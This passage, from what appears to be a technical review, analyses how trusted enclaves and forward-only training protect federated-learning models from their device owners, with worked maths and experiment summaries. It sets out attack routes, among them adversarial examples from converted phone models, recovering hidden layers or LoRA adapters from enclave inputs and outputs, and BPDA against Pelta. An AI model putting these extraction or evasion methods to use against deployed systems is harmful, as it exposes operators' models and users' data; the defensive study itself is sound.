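Many phone apps already contain models that can only run forwards. TensorFlow Lite, a common format for them, has no functions for computing gradients. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this stops white-box attacks.

They searched 173,905 Android apps, extracted 244 models, and tried to convert each one to PyTorch, which can compute gradients. Existing tools converted only 16. Many of the others used operations designed for phones, such as 8-bit integer arithmetic, that PyTorch could not compute gradients for. The researchers wrote a program that removed these operations or replaced them with equivalents, and it converted 226 of the 244 models. The outputs of most converted models differed from those of the originals by less than 0.1% of the output range.

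They then attacked nine image classifiers by computing adversarial examples on the converted copy of each and presenting them to the original. For comparison, they fine-tuned similar public models and used them as substitutes for the converted copies. At the largest perturbation they allowed, projected gradient descent fooled the original models on 96–100% of images when it used the converted copy and on 2–41% when it used a substitute.

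The paper's headline comparison, for a general object classifier, is more dramatic. Attacks using the converted copy succeeded 89.03% of the time, while attacks using the substitute succeeded 10.23% of the time, even with perturbations a hundred times larger. But that classifier was unusually fragile. With the smaller perturbations, the converted-copy attack fooled four of the other eight models less than 3% of the time. The substitutes were also weaker than the one Kim and colleagues gave their outsider, so a capable outsider might do better than these figures suggest.

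These models were already trained and deployed in apps, but a forward-only client without an enclave similarly has a readable model and software to run its forward pass. Feng and colleagues even present their method's compatibility with compressed models and inference-only hardware as an advantage.

Developers can make conversion harder by disguising the information in a phone model. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) does this, and existing tools could not convert the result to PyTorch. This should deter casual attackers, but the phone still has to hold everything it needs to run the model, so a determined attacker could try to write a better tool.

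### Four combinations

The table pairs each training method with each of the two places to keep the weights. The right-hand column applies only if the whole computation fits in the enclave and the enclave's isolation holds.

| Training method | Weights in the open | Weights in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | No protection for the model. The owner can copy it, compute any gradient and tailor an update. | Protects the weights, activations and gradients from the owner, if the update leaves encrypted. |
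| Forward-only | No protection for the weights. The client needs less memory, and may only be able to send a few numbers. | Protects the weights and activations from the owner with less memory. The server, and possibly the owner, sees the loss differences. |

Whether the owner can read the model therefore depends on the enclave. Forward-only training helps keep the model secret when it makes the enclave practical. None of the four combinations prevents data poisoning.

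Even without an enclave, forward-only training restricts one attack, in which a malicious client tries to impose a particular set of weights. In the version of *BAFFLE* where clients report after every batch, each client sends $K$ loss differences, and the server can move the weights only along the $K$ random directions that produced them. With 500 directions and 300,000 weights, the attacker could typically get less than 0.1% closer to its target in a round. The restriction may not help much against an attacker planting a backdoor, who can accept many different sets of weights. It also doesn't apply in the version where clients train for a whole pass over their data, because they upload full weight updates.

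An enclave could protect a model during federated training before forward-only methods came along. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* proposed this in 2019, with no change to the training algorithm. The survey warned that many phones might lack a suitable TEE and that those available might lack the memory or computing power for training, but it expected TEEs to improve. Feng and colleagues' argument relies on the same memory shortage, citing about 90 MB of usable memory on one generation of Intel processors. If enclaves on client devices become large enough for backpropagation, forward-only training will no longer be necessary to hide the weights.

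### The deployed model must stay sealed

Hiding the model during training achieves little if every phone later receives a readable copy for making predictions, as in the system Queyrut and colleagues describe. An attacker could wait for the finished model, and would miss only the earlier versions that some membership inference attacks use.

The enclave therefore has to keep the weights and make the predictions after training. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats hiding the model after training as almost the same problem as hiding it during training. It adds that an attacker can often reconstruct hidden parameters from predictions alone, and leaves open how to prevent this when a model is on millions of devices.

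Keeping the model sealed also makes it slower to use. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) report that running a whole model in a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. Training can wait until a phone is idle, but a keyboard has to suggest the next word while the user is typing. The operator could run the finished model on its own servers, but phones would then have to send the operator what people type, which federated learning was supposed to avoid.

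### The secret part must not be public already

An enclave can't hide weights that anyone can download. Operators often start from a public pre-trained model and fine-tune it on clients' data, so only the changes from fine-tuning are secret, and an attacker may not need them.

As with attacks between clients, adversarial examples computed on the public weights are more likely to work if the hidden weights are close to the public ones. The enclave's protection against evasion therefore depends partly on how much fine-tuning changes the model.

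There is evidence that attackers can often succeed using only the public model. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks computed on a public base model alone were nearly as effective as white-box attacks on image classifiers built from it. It also claims that they beat a black-box attack, but this is weaker evidence because the black-box attack was allowed only ten queries per image. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which studies models that classify recordings of brain activity, likewise warns that keeping the fine-tuned weights private does not necessarily stop attacks that start from the public model. Many private models may also be built from the same public model, in which case they share its weaknesses.

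In their largest experiment, Feng and colleagues started with a public MobileNet, an image model designed for phones, pretrained on the ImageNet data set. They trained only the final layers, which let them use as few as 20 perturbations per gradient estimate. But an enclave around that model would hide only those layers from anyone who had the public copy, and Arakelyan and colleagues found that classifiers with only their final layers fine-tuned were especially easy to attack through substitutes built on the same base model. The enclave could still protect what the private data had added, including some information about who was in that data.

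The training messages in a method like DeComFL also need protection. If the starting model is public, anyone who obtains the complete record of seeds and slopes and knows the training settings can replay the updates and recover the fine-tuned weights. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, that record would have been at most about 1 MB.

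## How well does an enclave protect a client that trains by backpropagation?

An enclave can also hide the model during backpropagation, but only if everything needed for training fits inside. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers working with phone-class hardware had between 3 and 30 MB of enclave memory, too little to train most networks by backpropagation. They put only some layers in the enclave or trained the model a piece at a time. This partial protection leaves some information exposed, and later researchers found that it was often enough for an attack to succeed.

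### What backpropagation keeps in memory

Take a network with 13 million weights, stored as 32-bit numbers of four bytes each. Suppose the client trains it with Adam, a popular *optimiser* (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes). For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient $g$ and another of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2.$$

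It then moves the weight by an amount roughly proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. The client therefore stores four numbers for every weight:

| What the client stores | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights | 52 MB |
| Gradients | 52 MB |
| Adam's two averages | 104 MB |
| Total before activations | 208 MB |

Activations take additional memory, and the amount depends on the shape of the network and the number of examples in a batch. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2022) uses a small image classifier called LeNet-5. Its five layers have about 88,500 weights, which take 0.35 MB. For a batch of 32 images, the images and the layers' outputs take about 1.1 MB, roughly three times as much as the weights.

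They also measured how much enclave memory each layer needed during training. The first layer has only 900 weights but needed 1.13 MB, nearly all of it for activations and their gradients. The last layer has 76,800 weights and needed 0.70 MB, mostly for the weights and their gradients. So a layer with few weights can still need a lot of enclave memory if it handles large images.

An ordinary program would use 208 MB, but a more careful one could use less. Plain gradient descent, the method in the original federated averaging, saves 104 MB because it needs no running averages. A program can also update each layer as soon as backpropagation reaches it and then discard that layer's gradient. It can discard some activations and recompute them later, which takes extra time. But it still needs the 52 MB of weights, as does a program that only runs forward passes.

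Training with Adam takes 16 bytes of memory per weight. Even if activations took no memory, a 30 MB enclave could train fewer than 1.9 million weights, and a 90 MB enclave about 5.6 million. The digit recogniser that McMahan and colleagues used in 2016, which has 1.66 million weights, would just about fit in the 30 MB enclave.

### Enclave memory then and now

On phones and small devices, the manufacturer typically reserves a fixed block of memory for TrustZone's Secure world. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) had 16 MB on one development board and 5 MB on another. Ait Messaoud and colleagues put the usual allowance for applications at 3 to 5 MB, while *Pelta* (Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni, 2023) reports up to 30 MB for some set-ups.

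| Hardware | Usable memory in the earlier studies | More recent position |
|---|---|---|
| Arm TrustZone | 3–30 MB | Still depends on the device maker, but researchers have built systems that run language models inside it |
| Intel SGX | About 90 MB | Up to 512 GB per server processor; Intel has dropped SGX from newer desktop and laptop chips |
| AMD SEV and Intel TDX | Not used in these studies | As much of a server's memory as its operator gives the virtual machine |
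| Virtual-machine enclaves on Arm devices | Not used in these studies | As much of the device's memory as the system can spare |

An SGX program that outgrows the protected memory can keep running, but the processor has to keep encrypting blocks of data, moving them to ordinary memory and fetching them back. In *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments*, Truong, Gallagher and colleagues (2021) identified this swapping and the decryption of large weight matrices as the two main causes of delay when a network makes predictions in an enclave. Training needs more memory than prediction, so swapping would start sooner.

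A client that owns servers, such as a hospital, no longer faces a shortage of enclave memory. A modern server enclave can hold the 13-million-weight network, its gradients, Adam's averages and a large batch of activations, so the client can run ordinary backpropagation inside it without the workarounds below.

Enclaves on phones are improving, although the evidence is mostly about prediction. *ASGARD* (2025) describes an enclave based on virtual machines that runs on an existing Android board and includes the board's AI accelerator, with negligible delay. In 2026 slides, Samsung Research reports a slowdown of about 10% for AI models running in a protected virtual machine on the device. Those models used 4-bit or 8-bit weights, which take up an eighth to a quarter of the memory of 32-bit weights. Backpropagation usually needs more precise numbers, so a phone that can hold a compressed model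 for prediction may still have difficulty training it.

### Hiding the last layers

*DarkneTZ* was an early attempt to fit part of a network into TrustZone. It puts the last few layers in the enclave, because earlier research had found that they reveal the most about which records were in the training data. One training step works as follows:

1. A program outside the enclave runs the first layers and passes their final activations in through shared memory.
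2. The enclave runs the hidden layers and calculates the loss, using the correct label that the outside program supplies.
3. The enclave runs backpropagation through the hidden layers and updates their weights.
4. It passes the remaining gradient out, so that the outside program can update the first layers.
5. When training ends, the enclave encrypts the hidden layers before saving them to the device's disk.

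Mo and colleagues tested this against the white-box membership inference attack from Nasr and colleagues. They trained the attacker's second network on half of the data, which is generous to the attacker. On CIFAR-100, 84.7% of the records that the attack identified as members of AlexNet's training set were members. With the last layer hidden, that fell to 51.1%, close to guessing. For ResNet, a deeper network, it fell from 88.3% to 50.6%. Hiding the first layers instead made little difference.

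Hiding the last layer added only about 3% to processor time for predictions and almost nothing for training. Filling the enclave with as many layers as possible added 10% to training time. A single prediction could take up to ten times as long, mainly because the device had to start the enclave first, but later predictions did not repeat that step. On the smaller board, the output layer alone took 4 MB of the 5 MB available when there were 1,000 possible classes.

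However, the experiment only tested an attacker who ignores the hidden layer. The owner can see what goes into it, because the layer before it runs outside, and may also see what comes out. If a hidden layer multiplies its input by a single weight, and the owner sees 2 go in and 6 come out, the weight must be 3. A classifier's last layer is only slightly harder to recover. Let $h$ be the activations entering it, $w_i$ and $b_i$ the weights and bias for class $i$, and $p_i$ the probability it gives that class. Then

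$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h + (b_i - b_j).$$

The owner knows the left-hand side and $h$, so each prediction gives one linear equation for each pair of classes. For a layer with 768 inputs, 769 suitable predictions would be enough to solve for all the differences, which determine the layer's predictions. The owner could then rebuild the layer and run the original attack.

This works only if the enclave releases accurate probabilities. Mo and colleagues tested three ways of limiting the output. In describing the experiment, they say that one returned a confidence score for every class, and they report that the attack still fell to about 50%. This is surprising because Nasr and colleagues found that a model's outputs alone reveal almost as much about membership as its activations do. Mo and colleagues later describe the same option as returning only the ranking of the classes,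 which would reveal much less. If the enclave returns only the most likely class, the calculation above becomes much slower, though the owner could still use those answers to train an imitation of the last layer.

The result also depends on the network. Ait Messaoud and colleagues tested the same kind of attack on LeNet-5 and measured its success by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. Hiding the last layer reduced the AUC from 0.95 to 0.85, and hiding the last four of the five layers reduced it by about another 5%. On AlexNet, hiding a single large layer near the end had a larger effect, reducing the AUC from 0.79 to 0.56.

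### Moving the hidden layers around

Other attacks work best on the first layers. In one, malware on the phone recovers the user's picture by reading the gradients during training and searching for an image that would produce the same ones. An owner who attacks the model has no use for this, since they already have the pictures. *DarkneTZ* can only hide neighbouring layers, so to stop both this attack and membership inference, it would have to hide every layer from the second through the last.

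Ait Messaoud and colleagues removed that restriction in a system called GradSec. They began by working out what the enclave must hide if it is to keep one layer's gradients secret. Concealing the gradients themselves isn't enough, because anyone who can read the layer's weights before and after a step can calculate

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_l} = \frac{W_l^{t} - W_l^{t+1}}{\eta}.$$

Anyone who sees a weight go from 3 to 2.8 with a step size of 0.05 can work out that its gradient was 4. So the enclave has to hold the layer's weights, inputs and outputs, and the gradient that backpropagation passes to the layer. The server should attest the enclave before sending it those weights, but TrustZone has no built-in attestation, so the device needs extra software or a separate security chip.

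In its static mode, GradSec hides the same layers throughout training. The table shows the resources used in one training round for LeNet-5 on a Raspberry Pi.

| Hidden layers | Purpose | Extra training time | Enclave memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Stop image reconstruction | 20% | 0.57 MB |
| Last | Limit membership inference | 212% | 0.70 MB |
| Second and last | Both | 235% | 1.27 MB |
| Second to last, as *DarkneTZ* would need | Both | 266% | 1.84 MB |

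These overheads are far higher than the 3–10% that Mo and colleagues reported. Much of the difference comes from counting the time to set aside enclave memory for the incoming weights. This took 4.68 seconds for the last layer, while training the whole unprotected network took 2.2 seconds. A client must set aside this memory whenever it receives a new model, so the overhead for federated learning should include that time, though a better memory allocator might reduce it.

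All five layers together need about 3 MB of memory, which would fit at the lower end of what Ait Messaoud and colleagues say TrustZone offers. For this network, then, hiding only some layers is more useful for saving time than for fitting within the memory limit. The same is not true of AlexNet, because one of its layers in the same paper has 16.8 million weights, or 67 MB.

GradSec's dynamic mode changes which layers it hides from round to round. It is meant to stop *property inference*, in which a client compares successive versions of the model to find out whether other people's data have some feature, such as a particular gender. This attack had an AUC of 0.99 with nothing hidden, and still 0.85 with four of the five layers permanently hidden. Hiding two neighbouring layers at a time, and changing which two, lowered the AUC to 0.78 and added 58% to training time on average. The best schedule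 hid layers 3 and 4 in 60% of rounds, layers 1 and 2 in 20%, and each of the other two pairs in 10%.

This does not defend against theft or evasion. Under that schedule, the last layer is readable in 90% of rounds, and layers 3 and 4 are readable in 30%. An owner who copies whatever is visible will soon have every layer, each at most a few rounds out of date. Ait Messaoud and colleagues designed GradSec to protect people's data, and gaps in the record of gradients help with that. In their attack tests, they simulated the enclave by deleting the protected layers' gradients from the attacker's data, so an attacker who tries to fill in the gaps more cleverly might do better.

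### Training one layer at a time

Mo, Haddadi and colleagues took another route in *PPFL* (2021). They kept all training inside the enclave but trained only one layer at a time:

1. The server sends the first layer with a small temporary classifier on top. Clients train the two together in their enclaves, and the server averages the results until they stop improving.
2. The server freezes the first layer, discards the temporary classifier, and adds the second layer with a new classifier.
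3. The client runs its data forwards through the frozen layer, but uses backpropagation only for the second layer and the classifier.
4. The process continues up to the last layer.

If the 13 million weights were spread evenly over ten layers, training one layer with Adam would take about 21 MB, plus memory for activations and the temporary classifier. That could fit in 30 MB. But the enclave needs enough memory for the largest layer, and AlexNet's 16.8-million-weight layer would need 268 MB.

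Mo, Haddadi and colleagues reported that their method defended against reconstruction, property inference and membership inference, while using up to about 15% more processor time, 18% more memory and 21% more energy on the client. It reached similar accuracy to ordinary federated learning in about half as many rounds. The method hides gradients better than partial shielding does, because the layer in training never leaves the enclave in readable form. However, the device's owner can eventually copy the whole model if the device saves space by running the frozen layers in ordinary memory, where the owner can read each one as soon as it is finished.

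The method's other weakness is that each layer learns to help a temporary classifier rather than to prepare data for the layers added after it. This seems to matter more for modern networks. *Marshaled Learning* (2026) reports that vision transformers trained with *PPFL* on a set of small photographs reached 27% accuracy, against 81% with federated averaging. Because the paper proposes a competing method, *PPFL* may not have been tuned carefully, but the gap is very large.

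### Hiding the first layers from an evasion attack

The methods so far mainly protect training data. Pelta, the defence from Queyrut and colleagues, is designed to stop evasion, so it hides the layers nearest the input. In the notation used earlier, the last step in calculating the input gradient is the multiplication $W_1^{\top} g_1$. Pelta keeps $W_1$ and the result in the enclave. The owner still sees a gradient at the boundary of the hidden part, but can't backpropagate it to the pixels.

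This takes little memory, even for a large vision transformer such as ViT-L/16. Queyrut and colleagues estimate that the hidden part is 1.34% of that model and takes about 15 MB. They also protected a pair of models, one of which is picked at random to classify each image. The pair needs less than 16 MB in the longer paper and up to 29 MB in the shorter one, where the hidden steps are slightly different.

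Pelta was tested against six attacks, on images that the models classified correctly before the attack. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent and APGD, a stronger version that adjusts its own step size.

| Model | Projected gradient descent, no shield | Projected gradient descent, with Pelta | APGD, no shield | APGD, with Pelta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 (vision transformer) | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0% | 90.6% |
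| ResNet-56 (convolutional) | 0% | 81.3% | 0% | 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 (convolutional) | 0% | 74.1% | 0% | 57.3% |

Shielding both models raised their accuracy under an attack designed for the pair from 27.2% to 98.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.8% to 87.0% on ImageNet. Shielding only the transformer left the other model with 0.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the attack concentrated on the model whose gradients were still accessible.

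The value of these numbers as evidence depends on the strength of the attack. The attacker in these tests replaced the hidden layers with a randomly chosen transformation that stretches the boundary gradient to the size of an image, which is close to a blind guess. The attack still fooled the convolutional models fairly often because their boundary gradients keep some of the image's layout. Queyrut and colleagues suggest hiding more layers of those models.

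A better attack has existed since 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. They developed it to defeat defences that include a step with no usable gradient. Against Pelta it would go like this:

1. The owner feeds inputs to the enclave and records what comes out.
2. The owner trains a small substitute network to imitate the hidden layers.
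3. For each attack step, the owner runs the image forwards through the real model, including the enclave.
4. The owner then runs backpropagation through the visible layers and the substitute, and changes the image accordingly.

The substitute can be approximate. In the single-weight model with $w=3$, $x=2$ and $y=5$, the true input gradient is 6. If the owner substitutes 2.7 for the hidden weight, the owner computes $2 \times 1 \times 2.7 = 5.4$. Both values are positive, and projected gradient descent uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attack step is the same. In a large network some of the signs will be wrong, but an attack can succeed if most of the important ones are right.

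Queyrut and colleagues have two replies. The first is that the attacker has limited time, because the server soon replaces the model. The second is that the attacker knows nothing about the first layers' weights, so it has to train the substitute from scratch, which gets harder as the enclave hides more of the model. The first reply applies only during training, since the final version of a model may stay on phones for months. The second is doubtful for models that start from public weights, because fine-tuning may leave the first layers close to the public version, which the attacker could then use as the substitute. They acknowledge this and answer that the operator can train its own first layers. Doing so gives up part of the benefit of starting from a public model.

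An owner attacking a vision transformer might not need to imitate the hidden part. Pelta hides the steps that cut the image into patches, multiply each patch by a matrix, and add fixed numbers that mark its position. The result has to leave the enclave because the next layer runs outside, so an owner who changes one pixel value and sees how the result changes can work out one row of the matrix. A 16-by-16 colour patch has 768 values and every patch shares the matrix, so a handful of specially made images would reveal all of it. The owner could then compute the exact input gradient. Queyrut and colleagues argue that hiding two learned steps leaves the owner uncertain about the hidden values, but the owner only needs the steps' combined effect, which is linear. They did not test this attack. It would be harder against the convolutional models in which Pelta also hides a nonlinear step.

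Queyrut and colleagues say that Pelta also does nothing against black-box attacks. They simulated the enclave and left its effect on speed for later work. They expect each switch in and out of the enclave to take between microseconds and milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice in a single prediction.

### What public models reveal about hidden layers

The problem with public weights affects most kinds of partial shielding. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang and colleagues compared schemes, including *DarkneTZ*, that hide different parts of a network, using models fine-tuned from public ones. Their attacker copies the layers it can read, fills the gaps with the matching layers of the public model, and trains the combination on a limited number of the real model's outputs. This produces a good imitation of the hidden model, and the attacker can then use the imitation for white-box attacks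 such as membership inference.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the existing schemes were much less safe than people had assumed. Hiding more layers can improve protection, but the number needed varied between models and data sets, so operators had no rule for choosing it in advance.

The trouble is that these schemes divide the model after training, when every layer already contains information from the private data. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called TEESlice that divides it before training. The developer freezes a public model, attaches small new pieces to it, and trains only those pieces on private data. The new pieces stay inside the enclave, and the public part can run outside because it contains nothing secret. In their tests, this protected the model as well as keeping all of it inside the enclave, with less than a tenth of the overhead and no loss of accuracy. Li,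 Zhang and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2025.

TEESlice is also a reasonable design for federated fine-tuning, since the client would only have to train the small pieces inside its enclave. But the tests covered models that a developer had already trained and was distributing for use. The method is designed to defend against model theft and membership inference. An attacker still has the whole public part of the model, and earlier evidence from Arakelyan and colleagues suggests that this can be enough for evasion.

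### Shielding the adapters of a large model

Large language models lend themselves to the same division, because LoRA already keeps the fine-tuned weights apart from the public ones. A layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ becomes

$$h = Wx + BAx,$$

where $W$ is the frozen public matrix and $A$ and $B$ are LoRA's small additional ones, together called an *adapter*. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With an inner dimension of 8, the adapter has 65,536, so training it with Adam takes about 1 MB for weights, gradients and averages.

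A client can keep every adapter in the enclave and leave the frozen weights to the device's graphics processor, but the enclave must then disguise the numbers that pass between them. Otherwise, the device's owner can read $x$ and $h$, calculate $Wx$, and subtract it from $h$ to get $BAx$. Doing this for 4,096 different inputs gives the product $BA$ exactly. A large model may also have an adapter in every layer, in which case each prediction needs many trips into the enclave and back.

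*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to reduce this traffic by shielding only the adapters that would most help an attacker steal the model. It adds random noise to the adapters during training and uses reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to rank them by how useful each would be to the attacker. It then prunes the chosen adapters, which shrinks both the weights in the enclave and the intermediate values that cross the boundary.

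Wang and colleagues tested the protection by measuring the accuracy of the imitation an attacker could build. It was about 39%, the same as when the enclave hid everything. Predictions were two to three times faster than with earlier partial shielding and used a quarter of the enclave memory. Their method therefore addresses the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found, at least for theft. In federated learning, however, the server would have to rank the adapters while clients were still training them, and the ranking might change during training. AegisGuard is a method for on-device predictions, so its results don't show whether such a ranking would work.

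Another group of methods leaves most weights outside the enclave in disguised form and uses a secret inside it to correct the results. Xiong (2025) reports in *LoRO* that this made predictions 1.49 times slower, against 112 times slower for running the whole model in the enclave. The whole-model slowdown is far larger than Samsung's 10%, probably because many enclaves can't use the graphics processor, while Samsung's figure may compare the same hardware with and without protection.

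Disguises of this kind have a poor record. *Game of Arrows* (2025) finds that existing lightweight schemes for language models leave the disguised weights pointing in much the same directions as the originals, so an attacker with the public model could match them up. LoRO, published later that year to address statistical weaknesses in earlier schemes, is too new to have faced many attacks.

### Splitting one network across several enclaves

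*Marshaled Learning* avoids leaving anything outside. It cuts the network into pieces small enough for a client's enclave and gives the pieces to a group of clients, who train the whole network together:

1. The server divides the network into, say, three pieces and the clients into groups of three.
2. The first client's enclave runs the first piece on its own data, encrypts the resulting activations, and sends them to the second client's enclave.
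3. The second enclave runs the second piece and passes its activations to the third, which finishes the forward pass and calculates the loss.
4. The gradients travel back along the same chain in encrypted form, and each enclave updates its piece.
5. The clients take turns at the front of the chain, so that the network learns from everyone's data. The groups regularly average their versions of each piece.

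No owner can read any of the weights, so the attacks on partial shielding don't apply. The researchers report accuracy around 2 to 5 percentage points higher than other methods reached within the same memory limit. Much of the advantage comes from being able to train a bigger network. On CIFAR-100, for example, a 34-layer network trained this way reached 63.8%, while a nine-layer network trained by federated averaging reached 58.8%.

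The paper's abstract gives the extra computation as about one to three times that of training without enclaves, but the detailed results include worse cases. With two clients in each group, a batch took 1.9 times as long for a ResNet, 2.4 times for a vision transformer, and 6.1 times for EfficientNet, a network designed to be light. Longer chains were a little slower, and with four clients the vision transformer took 2.9 times as long. The researchers ran these tests with SGX on cloud servers, where enclave memory is plentiful, so the results show the time added by encryption and communication but not how the method would run on phones.

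Using phones as clients would also cause delays. In federated averaging, a phone can train alone for several minutes and upload once. Here, every batch has to pass through every client in the group and back, so one slow or disconnected phone holds up the others. *Marshaled Learning* deals with slow clients by borrowing a faster one from another group. In one test, this made training 2.8 times faster but reduced accuracy from 62.7% to 57.0%. With two slow clients, accuracy fell to 46.9%.

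The chain also makes clients depend on one another's enclaves. In ordinary federated learning, a client's examples never leave its device, but in the chain, activations computed from those examples are sent to another person's phone, which decrypts them inside its enclave. If that phone's owner broke into the enclave, they would get part of the model and could try to reconstruct the other client's data from the activations. For hospitals with reliable connections and modern servers, the extra risk is hard to justify, because each server's enclave could probably hold the entire model.

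## How can a client help train a model using forward passes alone?

The methods described so far keep backpropagation and reduce how much of the model each enclave has to train. Forward-only training drops backpropagation, so the enclave only has to run the model. The client changes all the weights slightly at random, measures how much the loss changes, and repeats this many times. The server combines the measurements into an estimate of the gradient. The estimate is noisy, and the basic way to reduce the noise is to run more forward passes.

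### From loss differences to a gradient

The obvious way to find a gradient without backpropagation is to change one weight at a time and see what happens to the loss. A network with 300,000 weights would then need at least 300,000 forward passes for a single training step. Feng and colleagues change every weight at once instead. Let $\delta$ be a list of small random changes, one for each weight. The client runs the model with these changes added, runs it again with them subtracted, and calculates the loss difference:

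$$\Delta\ell = \ell(w+\delta) - \ell(w-\delta) \approx 2\,\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(w).$$

This is a *finite difference*, which approximates a slope by comparing the loss at two nearby points. It measures the slope in the direction $\delta$ but gives no information about other directions. To turn it into an estimate of the whole gradient, multiply it by $\delta/2\sigma^2$:

$$\frac{\delta}{2\sigma^2}\,\Delta\ell \approx \frac{\delta\delta^{\top}}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla\ell(w).$$

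Each entry of $\delta$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ (here a number, not the nonlinear function from the earlier formulas). The square of an entry averages $\sigma^2$, and the product of two different entries averages zero. The matrix $\delta\delta^{\top}/\sigma^2$ therefore averages to the identity matrix, and multiplying the gradient by the identity leaves it unchanged. A single estimate may be far off, but averaging over many draws reduces the error.

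The formula is only approximate because the loss curves between the two points. *Stein's identity* gives an exact result for a slightly different function, the smoothed loss $\ell_\sigma(w) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(w+\delta)]$, which is the average loss over all the random changes:

$$\nabla \ell_\sigma(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\delta}{2\sigma^2}\,\Delta\ell\right].$$

The proof, which Feng and colleagues give in their supplement, starts by writing the average as an integral over the perturbed weights $u = w+\delta$:

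$$\ell_\sigma(w) \propto \int \ell(u)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u-w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)du.$$

Now $w$ appears only in the exponential. Differentiating the exponential with respect to $w$ multiplies it by $(u-w)/\sigma^2$, which is $\delta/\sigma^2$. So the gradient of the smoothed loss is the average of $\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\ell(w+\delta)$, and the client's software never has to differentiate the loss. Since $-\delta$ is as likely as $\delta$, the average of $-\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\ell(w-\delta)$ is the same, and averaging the two gives the identity. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the smoothed loss approaches the real one.

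In practice, the server averages over $K$ perturbations:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\delta_k}{2\sigma^2}\,\Delta\ell_k.$$

Take a model with two weights, $w=(1,2)$, and a single training example, $x=(1,1)$ and $y=1$. Let the loss be $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$. The prediction is 3, so the loss is 2 and the true gradient is $(w\cdot x-y)\,x=(2,2)$. With $\sigma=0.1$, two perturbations give:

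| Perturbation $\delta$ | Loss at $w+\delta$ | Loss at $w-\delta$ | Loss difference | $\delta/2\sigma^2$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.2) | 1.805 | 2.205 | −0.4 | (5, −10) | (−2, 4) |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 2.645 | 1.445 | 1.2 | (10, 5) | (12, 6) |

The average estimate is $(5,5)$, which has the right direction but is 2.5 times too long. The direction is exactly right by luck, because the two perturbations happen to be equally long and at right angles, so together they cover both directions evenly. The first perturbation alone would have given the wrong sign for the first weight. The estimate is too long because both perturbations happen to be longer than usual.

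The length matters because the server multiplies the estimate by the step size. With a step size of 0.4, the true gradient would move the weights to $(0.2, 1.2)$ and cut the loss from 2 to 0.08. The estimate moves them to $(-1, 0)$, where the loss is still 2. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate cuts the loss to 0.5. Noisy estimates therefore usually require smaller steps, and so more of them.

### One round of BAFFLE

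The published algorithm works as follows:

1. The server sends every client the current weights, or the latest change to them, along with the code for computing loss differences. It can have this code run in an enclave.
2. The server sends a four-byte seed, from which the server and all the clients generate the same $K$ perturbations.
3. For each perturbation, the client runs its data through the model twice and calculates the loss difference.
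4. The clients agree on masks that cancel out, add them to their loss differences, and upload $K$ masked numbers each.
5. For each perturbation, the server takes a weighted average of the clients' numbers, and the masks disappear.
6. The server calculates $\hat g$ from the averages and takes a step downhill.

The server can average the clients' loss differences because every client used the same perturbations. Suppose client A holds two thirds of the data and measures a loss difference of 1.2, while client B holds one third and measures 0.6. The weighted average is 1.0, which is what a single computer with all the data would have measured.

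Each client divides its mask by its share of the data so that the masks cancel in the weighted average. With masks of 0.3 and −0.3, A uploads $1.2+0.45=1.65$ and B uploads $0.6-0.9=-0.3$. The weighted average is still 1.0.

For a network with 300,000 weights and $K=500$, each client uploads 2 kB instead of 1.2 MB. It still downloads 1.2 MB of weights, so total traffic falls by only about half.

### How wrong is the estimate?

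Let $n$ now stand for the number of weights being trained. Feng and colleagues use a theorem about random matrices to bound the error at about

$$\frac{\lVert \hat g-\nabla\ell\rVert}{\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert} \le C_0\sqrt{\frac{n}{K}},$$

where $C_0$ is a constant. Halving this bound takes four times as many perturbations. A direct calculation for normally distributed perturbations gives a typical relative error of $\sqrt{(n+1)/K}$, ignoring curvature. In the two-weight example, that is 1.22, and the actual error was 1.5.

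These errors are very large in a real network. With 300,000 weights and 500 perturbations, the error is typically about 24 times as long as the gradient. If the gradient's entries were all about the same size, the estimate would get the sign of each one right only about 52% of the time.

Training can still work because those small advantages add up over hundreds of thousands of weights, and the noise in one step is independent of the noise in the next. Also, the estimate never points uphill, apart from errors due to curvature. Its product with the true gradient is

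$$\hat g\cdot\nabla\ell \approx \frac{1}{K\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\delta_k\cdot\nabla\ell\right)^2,$$

which cannot be negative. Even the estimate $(-2,4)$ in the example has a positive product with $(2,2)$. A small enough step will therefore reduce the loss on the data that the clients used, unless every perturbation happens to be at right angles to the gradient.

The perturbations must be small for the approximation to hold, but if they are too small, rounding error hides the change in the loss. Feng and colleagues used $\sigma=10^{-4}$, the smallest value that caused no numerical problems in their experiments.

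### Accuracy against backpropagation

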